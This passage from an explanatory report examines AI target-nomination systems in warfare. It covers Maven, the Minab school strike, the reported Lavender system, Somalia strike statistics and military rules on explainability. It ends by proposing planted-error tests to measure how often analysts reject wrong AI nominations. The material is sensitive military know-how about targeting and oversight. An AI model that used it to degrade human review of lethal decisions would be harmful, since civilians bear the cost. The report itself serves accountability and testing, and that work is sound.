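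Feedback in operations can be wrong as well as late. On its page *US Forces in Somalia*, the monitoring group Airwars estimates that US strikes there have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five. In October 2026 the US Africa Command finished assessing reports that 10 to 12 civilians had died near the town of Jamaame. It confirmed carrying out strikes in the area but found too little evidence to link them to the deaths, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*.

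Civilian deaths don't prove that a nomination was wrong, since a strike on a real target can also kill people nearby. But a unit that treats every unconfirmed report of such deaths as a success will overestimate its detector's accuracy. Suppose 15 of 100 strikes hit something that was not a target, and investigators confirm three of those errors. The unit will record 97% of the strikes as correct when only 85% were, and engineers who calibrate confidence scores against that record will set them 12 points too high.

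### What an analyst can check in an image

In the pipe truck example, the analyst can look again, ask for another image, or wait to see whether anyone unloads the truck. These checks don't depend on the detector, so they can reveal its mistakes, but the truck may leave before the analyst finishes them.

Checking an image works less well when the label describes what a place is used for. On 28 February 2026, two US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the targeting is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation. The building stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base,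 and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings.

The site still had its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

In this account, the error started with an outdated label that people had supplied years before, not with a detector that mistook a school for a barracks. A well-calibrated score for recognising buildings would not have helped, because the building was there. Showing the current image beside the date of the last human review might have helped, if anyone had time to compare them.

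The officials also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If the officials are right, staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the software had checked the intelligence. None of the experiments described so far tested that kind of overreliance, because their displays always gave people a recommendation to judge.

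After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the newspaper that the feature had already caught some anomalies. To judge it, one would also need to know how many wrong targets it missed and how many correct ones it flagged.

A second model may not catch such an error, even with new images. Vals AI, a research company, gave general-purpose AI models high-resolution satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to identify military targets. One image showed a playground with children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of ordinary runs, according to *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, a report on the test by the Albanian news outlet Albeu. Vals AI cautions that its study does not measure targeting accuracy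 in real combat. Still, an analyst who opened the same image could see the playground without relying on a model.

The official explanation may differ from what the unnamed officials have said. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the elections at the earliest. The causes were still not public by late November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. The main official finding so far is the September conclusion of a United Nations fact-finding mission that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

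### What a signals score predicts

Signals work covers at least two kinds of evidence, and the experimental findings apply differently to each. One kind is the content of a call. If an explanation quotes a speaker who says the launcher moves tonight, the analyst can open the transcript, check the translation and ask who was speaking. Students answering the law-school questions described earlier could similarly check a written explanation against the text.

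The other kind of evidence is the pattern of who calls whom, when and from where. Software can use this pattern to nominate a person, but the data often contain nothing the analyst could read to confirm or refute the claim. The nomination also usually combines several claims: that the phone belongs to this person, that the person is a member of the group, and that the person is carrying the phone now. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. A confidence score for membership alone would leave out the risk that either of the other two claims is false.

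The score also has a different basis. Engineers who train a launcher detector can sometimes find out what an object really was, for instance because someone on the ground looked. For membership of an armed group, the training labels are mostly earlier judgements by analysts, who may themselves have relied on phone records. A calibrated score of 87% then means that past analysts would have labelled 87 of 100 such people as members. The actual chance of membership is

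s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₀

Here s is the score. Among people with that score, m₁ is the share of those labelled "member" who really are members, and m₀ is the share of those labelled "not a member" who really are members. If m₁ is 77% and m₀ is 5%, a score of 87% corresponds to a 68% chance of membership. A calibration test that used more labels from the same analysts would find no error.

New data may not correct this. If everyone an analyst accepts is added to the training set as a confirmed member, the next version of the software is trained on the previous version's mistakes as if they were correct. Its scores can then rise and match the labels more closely, while the share of real members among its nominations stays the same or falls.

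A related problem is that an explanation can be accurate but only weak evidence for the nomination. Suppose the screen gives "shares contacts with known members" as the reason, and the analyst confirms the contacts in the call records. Relatives, neighbours, doctors and shopkeepers also share contacts with members. If the description fits 90% of members and 20% of everyone else, its likelihood ratio is 4.5. Where one adult in 50 is a member, a match raises the odds of membership from 1:49 to 4.5:49, a probability of about 8%.

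The analyst has verified that the explanation is true, but the person is still probably not a member. This is Fok and Weld's distinction between verifying a reason and verifying a conclusion. The label "known" can also be wrong, and when an analyst wrongly labels one man a member, everyone he calls looks more suspicious. If the contacts already raised the score, an analyst who treats the explanation as further support counts the same evidence twice, as with shared sources.

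Evidence from a source other than the phone data would help if members and non-members rarely have it in common. For example, an entry on a hospital's staff list might count against membership, and one on a captured roster might support it. Such records may not exist for most of the people on a long list.

### Lavender

The best-known reported case is Lavender, a system that Israel's military is said to have used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The detailed claims come from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Common Dreams reports that he spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had been involved first-hand in using AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024), which could not verify their claims, notes that the article names none of them.

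According to these officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with the people in its training data, who included some civil defence workers as well as militants. People with high ratings became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. In the officers' account, excerpted from the investigation in Longreads (2024), the army approved the use of the lists without requiring a thorough check of why the machine had chosen a person or of the raw intelligence behind the choice. One officer said that people often spent about 20 seconds on a name, just to make sure the target was male, although they knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

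A rating based on how many characteristics a person matches is not a probability, so a rating of 87 need not mean an 87% chance that the person is a militant. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret. If it is the share of marked people who were not militants, the full list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 wrong nominations. It can't be the share of all Gazans who were wrongly marked, because a tenth of more than two million people is far more than 37,000. Calculating the figure also required someone to judge who counted as a militant, which is the same difficulty as with the training labels.

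At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The three-minute review discussed earlier would take 1,850 hours. How the officer used the time matters more than its length, though. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong and 20 of those 100 are women. Checking that the target is male rejects 20% of the wrong nominations and leaves 80 wrong names among the remaining 980. The officer can make this check quickly and reliably, but it has little to do with whether a man belongs to an armed group.

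The Israeli military disputes this account, maintaining that the data are only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, an online digest of the coverage, says that the military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before strikes. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

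The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a system can be officially advisory while the people it advises approve nearly everything. Knowing how often officers rejected wrong nominations would do much to settle the matter, but neither account includes that rate. The reporting also does not show what effect a better display would have had. Officers who were not required to ask why the machine chose a name would probably not have read an explanation.

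### Maven's users and the "accept" button

The most direct public description of a person using Maven comes from Katrina Manson. She describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, changed his mind, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little indication of why the machine had flagged them. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) retells the story.

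This may be overreliance, but it is one person's experience at second hand, and the story does not include how many of the nominations were wrong. If nearly all were right, clicking "accept" each time was mostly appropriate. His change of mind could also have been reasonable, since people learn from watching a system perform. But a run of correct nominations is weak evidence that a system is reliable enough to go unchecked. A system that is right 90% of the time will produce ten correct nominations in a row about 35% of the time, so a targeter could easily see such a run and conclude that checking was a waste of effort.

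One possible reason checking might lapse is the reported volume of targets. According to GZERO Media's figures, which also come from Manson, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Reviewing 5,000 nominations at three minutes each would take 250 hours a day, or 32 people on eight-hour shifts. At 30 seconds each, six people would be enough. The volume alone therefore isn't enough to work out how long each review takes, because that also depends on the number of reviewers.

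Reports from the war with Iran give some idea of the pressure on analysts. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that preparing lists of proposed targets took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours of staff work in past conflicts. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. According to 72news.ru, the Pentagon counted 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

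These totals measure different things. The 5,000 is what the software could process in a day, the 13,000 is what US forces hit, and "supported" could mean anything from finding a target to drawing it on a map. None of them shows how many nominations people rejected.

### Why the Somalia figures cannot isolate a display

Another approach is to see whether fewer civilians died after the software arrived. Shabibi tried this in the November 2026 analysis for Airwars, published jointly with The Intercept. US special forces began using Maven in Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle airbase. Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia cover the two years before and the two years after that. The counts in the first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's version.

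| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. With so few strikes, a gap that large would appear about one time in four if the underlying risk had not changed.

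Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules alone could plausibly account for some of the rise. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports an investigation of 884 air operations that linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and found that night attacks caused the largest share of those casualties.

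The records are uneven as well. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, Airwars' data are valuable but, without careful caveats, can lead to wrong conclusions about whether the US campaign is growing. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, which Shabibi concedes makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The analysis also found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair answer to claims that it did, but data this limited could hide a moderate improvement as easily as a moderate deterioration.

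Even a complete list of AI-assisted strikes would not isolate the effect of a confidence score or an explanation. For strikes that begin with a machine's nomination,

wrong strikes = nominations × share wrong × (1 − rejection rate) × share that pass later checks

Suppose a unit reviews 100 nominations, 20 of them wrong. Its analysts reject 70% of the wrong ones, and half of the remaining six pass the later checks, leading to three wrong strikes. A new system then produces 300 nominations with the same share of errors, and a better display helps analysts reject 80% of the wrong ones. If half of the remaining 12 pass the later checks, six wrong strikes follow. Civilian harm from wrong nominations has doubled, even though the analysts catch a larger share of them.

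Strike records can't separate these factors because nominations that analysts reject don't lead to strikes. Inquiries into single strikes have a narrower purpose. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), the Pentagon investigated a 2018 drone strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child, and found that those responsible had followed standard procedures. People can follow every procedure and still accept a wrong nomination, so such a finding can't show whether a box or a score on a screen changed anyone's decision.

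## What military rules require and how a display could be tested

Most military documents on AI require that someone be able to explain the system, or that operators get training and a screen they can understand. The main American, British and NATO documents do not set the share of wrong nominations that analysts should reject. A unit could measure the share its analysts do reject by planting known wrong nominations in realistic work. Comparing two displays would take at least 150 planted errors for each display, and usually many more.

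### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the whole department. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published revision, so the 2023 text is still the version to use in December 2026.

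The directive requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Staff must therefore be able to explain the system, but the software need not explain each nomination to the operator. The screen must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status. A light showing that a sensor works would count as status, but the chance that a truck is a launcher probably would not, and the directive does not require a display to show it. The directive uses "confidence" to mean the assurance that testing provides about a weapon.

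The military services must also train operators and make sure they and their commanders understand a system's capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action against it.

It is less clear whether these duties cover the software that nominated our truck. The directive applies only to weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that cues possible targets to an operator, provided the operator selects the target. A recogniser built into a helicopter's gunsight would probably count, but the same recogniser might not if it were in an intelligence centre, sending boxes to a shared map.

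CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, and that the update should also cover software that selects targets. Its proposed definition applies to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A display that waits for an analyst to click "accept" could still fall outside it, although CSIS also wants the directive to cover any software whose actions can lead to a kill.

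Even when the directive applies, its strictest review does not cover nominations. Before the department fields certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that the interface and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. If an operator selects the targets, the weapon is exempt from this review but still needs ordinary testing.

The directive's definitions are also ambiguous about wrong nominations that an analyst accepts. It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If an analyst accepts the pipe truck and a missile hits it, the engagement was arguably intended, because the analyst chose that object. But the directive also lists human error, faulty human-machine interaction and decoys among the causes of failure, and requires realistic testing to keep failures rare.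 A tester could cite that requirement as a reason to measure the rejection rate.

### US rules that cover decision aids

The Secretary of Defense adopted the Pentagon's five AI Ethical Principles in a 2020 memorandum. They apply to analysts' software as well as weapons. The "traceable" principle calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and for methods, data sources and documentation to be auditable. The "reliable" principle calls for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. Neither principle mentions a confidence score or an explanation for each output.

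A 2021 memorandum added six tenets for putting the principles into practice. Alissa Czyz directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. She told NPR that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The principles have more force for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapon systems to be consistent with them. The same recogniser may therefore be subject to firmer rules inside a weapon than on an analyst's screen, even though an error in either place could lead to the same strike.

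GAO's resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), examined a selection of the department's AI projects, including one for automatic target recognition. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and that three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 planned efforts to implement the tenets were incomplete in April 2026, and that the responsible division had filled three of its ten posts in February.

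In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that prioritizes speed. GAO still treats the principles as the basis of the department's approach. But under the strategy, a new board can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The principles and the directive are department policy rather than statute, so on its face the board's power could cover both.

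The June memorandum from the White House covers intelligence software as well as weapons. It requires all AI adopted by the agencies that use them to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not require explainability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when needed. A unit can hardly do this if its analysts can't recognise wrong nominations. The memorandum also orders training in the limits of AI, and it gave officials until early October to submit standard testing methods for review. Those methods could include a test of analysts, but the memorandum does not require one.

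The military has also revised its targeting doctrine, but the latest public edition of *JP 3-60* is from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed a revision approved in April 2026, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, though that could be true even if the analyst accepts every nomination.

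Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee approved such rules in July, but committee approval does not make them law.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the source of the likelihood terms described earlier, sets binding rules for what analysts in the US intelligence agencies write, including how they explain uncertainty in their judgements. It was not designed for detector scores. An analyst who copies "87% confidence" from the screen into a report may therefore break the directive, even though showing the score on the screen does not. In 2024 NGA, the imagery agency, announced a pilot scheme to accredit AI models that work with imagery, along with training for the people who build and use them. Accreditation can establish how often a model is wrong, but measuring how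 often analysts notice its errors requires a separate test.

### Allied and international texts

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, which are a political commitment by its member states. They cover military AI generally. One of them, "explainability and traceability", calls for applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review procedures.

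The United Kingdom's JSP 936, published in 2024, is an internal directive that the Ministry of Defence must follow for all its AI. It puts into practice an earlier set of principles, which say that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in ways to achieve this. These principles apply more directly to what an analyst sees on screen than the American ones do, because they mention outputs. But an analyst who fully understands what an 87% confidence score means can still mistakenly accept the pipe truck as a target.

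The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is not legally binding. It covers more than weapons, and it calls for training that helps people understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Analysts who review target nominations face this risk, but the declaration includes no measure of whether the training worked.

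A United Nations group of government experts has been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2025 drafts were not binding and dealt with systems that can select and engage a target without a human user's intervention. A nomination that waits for an analyst falls outside that description. States also disagree about the terms, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of these weapons.

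The binding rule closest to requiring analysts to catch errors is a general duty under the law of war, which applies whether or not AI is used. Those who plan an attack must do what is feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The rule does not specify an acceptable error rate, and what is feasible depends on circumstances. For example, if a commander allows 30 seconds per nomination, that limit largely determines what an analyst can feasibly check.

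### Three different demands

These documents mix three requirements: that engineers or auditors can find out how the system works, that operators see something useful, and that they catch the system's errors.

| | Binding | Covers decision aids | Explainable to engineers or auditors | Shown to the operator | Operator catches errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, in the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system | Yes | Clear controls and system status | Training and realistic testing, but no rate |
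| Pentagon AI principles | Policy, firmer for weapons | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Directive 203 | Yes, in US intelligence agencies | Covers analysts' reports | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| JSP 936 | Yes, in the UK ministry | Yes | Yes | Outputs people can understand | No rate |
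| Political Declaration | No | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Training against automation bias |

A display can meet the demands for documentation and information while making analysts worse at catching errors. The invented display described at the start cut an analyst's rejection rate for wrong nominations from 70% to 40%. Its makers could still have documented the training data, reported a low calibration error, passed an audit, and put a score and a coloured overlay on every nomination. An inspector could approve all of that even though the display doubled the number of pipe trucks that reached the target list.

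A rule that requires an explanation could favour the worse display. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, students who saw a written explanation corrected fewer of the machine's errors than students who saw its probabilities, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. A buyer who checked only whether a display included an explanation would have chosen the written explanation without measuring either correction rate.

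Training alone does not ensure that people apply what they learn. The Bonn students passed a test on how their messages were calculated, but many still counted the shared evidence more than once. Analysts could likewise pass an exam on the detector's limits and still accept a wrong nomination during a busy shift.

Catching errors doesn't depend on meeting the other two demands either. A detector that nobody can explain, and that shows only a plain box with no score, would fail an audit under most of these documents, but skilled analysts with a second image and enough time might still reject nearly all of its wrong nominations.

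### Reasons to require explanations anyway

Explanations can be worth requiring even if they never help an analyst reject a nomination, because engineers can use them to find faults before a system goes into service. If saliency maps show that a detector recognises launchers by the soil at one test site, engineers could retrain it and prevent thousands of wrong nominations, including those an analyst would have accepted.

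Investigators need explanations after something goes wrong. If a missile hits the pipe truck, they will want to know whether the detector mistook the pipes for a launch tube, three agencies repeated one intercept, or someone entered an old label by hand, because each error needs a different fix. To find out, they need the original image, the model version, the threshold, and the sources behind the score. They can recompute a saliency map later, but only if someone saved the model and the image.

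These uses set a stricter standard for explanations than the analyst's decision does. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation need not describe the machine's real reasoning, but their argument is about single decisions. An engineer or an investigator needs to know that reasoning, and a fluent paragraph from a language model that played no part in choosing the label would mislead both.

Accountability also requires a record of the conditions the analyst worked under. The White House memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for how they use AI at every level of command. To judge whether an analyst or a commander acted reasonably, a reviewer has to know what was on the screen, how long the analyst had, and whether the software offered any way to look further. Without those details, a record of the software's explanations could be unfair to the analyst. For example, a reviewer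 might blame an analyst for accepting a wrong nomination because the system gave its reasons, without knowing that the analyst had to click a button to see them and had only 20 seconds for each object.

### A test with planted errors

Testers can find out whether a display helps analysts catch errors by planting wrong nominations and counting how many the analysts reject. Airport security services already test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Hood called for assessing the human and the machine together, and a planted-error test would do that for target review.

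The best errors to plant are the detector's own past mistakes, with the scores and explanations it produced at the time. If testers put the label "launcher" on a picture of a tractor, analysts will catch the error too easily, and the testers will have to invent a score. Testers should confirm what each object was through a ground visit or another source that doesn't rely on an analyst's earlier decision. The set should include pipe trucks that the detector scored highly, decoys, objects in unfamiliar weather, and old labels on places whose use has changed, as at the school in Minab. Testers should report the rejection rate for each kind of error separately, because a display that helps with blurred images may not help with decoys.

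Wrong nominations should be about as common in the test as in real work. Analysts tend to reject a larger share of wrong nominations when these are common, so a test with too many of them would make almost any display look safer than it is. The pace, the other available images and the shift length should also match real work.

One group of analysts would see only the box and label, a second would also see the score, and a third would see all of these plus an explanation. Testers should assign the displays at random and show each planted image equally often with each display, so that no display is tested on easier images. This avoids the problem in See and colleagues' experiment, where the images with badly placed boxes may also have been the harder ones.

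The results should include both the share of wrong nominations that analysts reject and the share of right ones they reject by mistake. For example, analysts using the plain box might reject 60% of wrong nominations and 10% of right ones.

| | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| New display A | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | −0.30 |
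| New display B | 75% | 19% | 1.55 | −0.10 |

Analysts catch the same number of wrong nominations with either new display. Display A makes them better at telling launchers from trucks, while display B mostly makes them more cautious. A unit might still prefer B to the plain box if forwarding a wrong target is far worse than missing a real one, but it could probably get the same result more easily by telling analysts to be stricter.

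### How many planted errors it takes

Suppose testers want to detect a rise in the rejection rate from 60% to 75%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, in either direction, and want an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. If every decision is independent, the number of planted errors per display is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

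The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.75,

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

or about 150. A smaller improvement takes far more: about 350 per display to tell 60% from 70%, and nearly 1,500 to tell 60% from 65%. Testers who compare three displays in pairs need a stricter limit to avoid chance findings, which raises 150 to about 200.

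Decisions are not independent, however, because each analyst judges many nominations. A careful analyst rejects most of the planted errors and a trusting one accepts most of them, so fifteen decisions by one person provide less information than one decision each by fifteen people. The correction is the same one that applies to partly dependent reports. If each analyst judges m planted errors, and two decisions by the same analyst have a correlation of ρ, testers must multiply the total by

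1 + (m − 1)ρ

With a correlation of 0.1, which is a guess, the numbers for each display are:

| Planted errors per analyst | Multiply by | Planted errors needed | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 210 | 42 |
| 15 | 2.4 | 360 | 24 |
| 30 | 3.9 | 585 | 20 |

Showing each analyst more images hardly helps beyond a certain point. At this correlation, the test needs at least 15 analysts per display, no matter how many errors each one sees. Setter and colleagues had 12 analysts in total.

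Testers can reduce these numbers by having each analyst use both displays in separate sessions, with different images. They can then compare each analyst's results across the two displays, so it matters less that some analysts are more trusting than others. If the display affects everyone about equally, testers again need only around 150 planted errors per display. The order of the sessions should vary between analysts, because people may carry habits from one display to the next, as they did after working with Swaroop and colleagues' timer.

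The test also needs varied images. If 24 analysts all judge the same 15 trucks, the test produces 360 decisions but little evidence about how analysts would judge other trucks. Different analysts should see different planted errors if the archive has enough suitable images.

A test with a realistic share of errors takes a long time. If 5% of the queue is wrong and all the errors are planted, 360 planted errors require 7,200 nominations per display. Split among 24 analysts, that is 300 nominations each per display, which takes 15 hours at three minutes per nomination or two and a half hours at 30 seconds. A large intelligence agency could manage either. The queue also has enough correct nominations to measure how often analysts mistakenly reject them. Detecting a rise in that rate from 10% to 15% takes about 680 correct nominations per display before the correction for repeated judgements,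 and this queue has 6,840.

A result of "no significant difference" would still need careful interpretation, because even a test of this size misses a real 15-point improvement one time in five and will usually miss a five-point one. Testers should publish the range of differences that fits their data, so that buyers can see whether the test rules out a useful gain.

### Signals nominations and live queues

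Planting errors is harder in signals work, because testers often don't know who belongs to an armed group. They could ask volunteers to carry phones during an exercise and play members, relatives and shopkeepers, so that the testers would know every role. But the volunteers might not call one another the way real families and fighters do, so the rejection rate from an exercise would be a weaker guide than one from archived images.

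Analysts who know about a test may also work more carefully than usual. In principle, testers could avoid this by planting errors in the live queue at a low rate. At one per 100 nominations, an analyst who reviews 120 nominations an hour would see about ten planted errors in an eight-hour shift, and the unit would collect 150 in about 16 shifts. If analysts rejected 70% of the 150, the 95% range would be roughly 63 to 77%, or wider after correcting for repeated judgements. At 20 nominations an hour, collecting 150 planted errors would take about 94 shifts.

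Planting test nominations in a live queue carries a serious risk, though. The software would have to remove every planted nomination that analysts accepted before it reached the target list, and if it failed once, someone could strike a real truck at real coordinates. A replayed queue with no connection to the targeting system is safer, even if analysts know that some of it is a test. The unit would need to repeat the test after engineers retrain the detector or the weather changes, because the earlier rejection rate was measured on the mistakes the detector made before the change.
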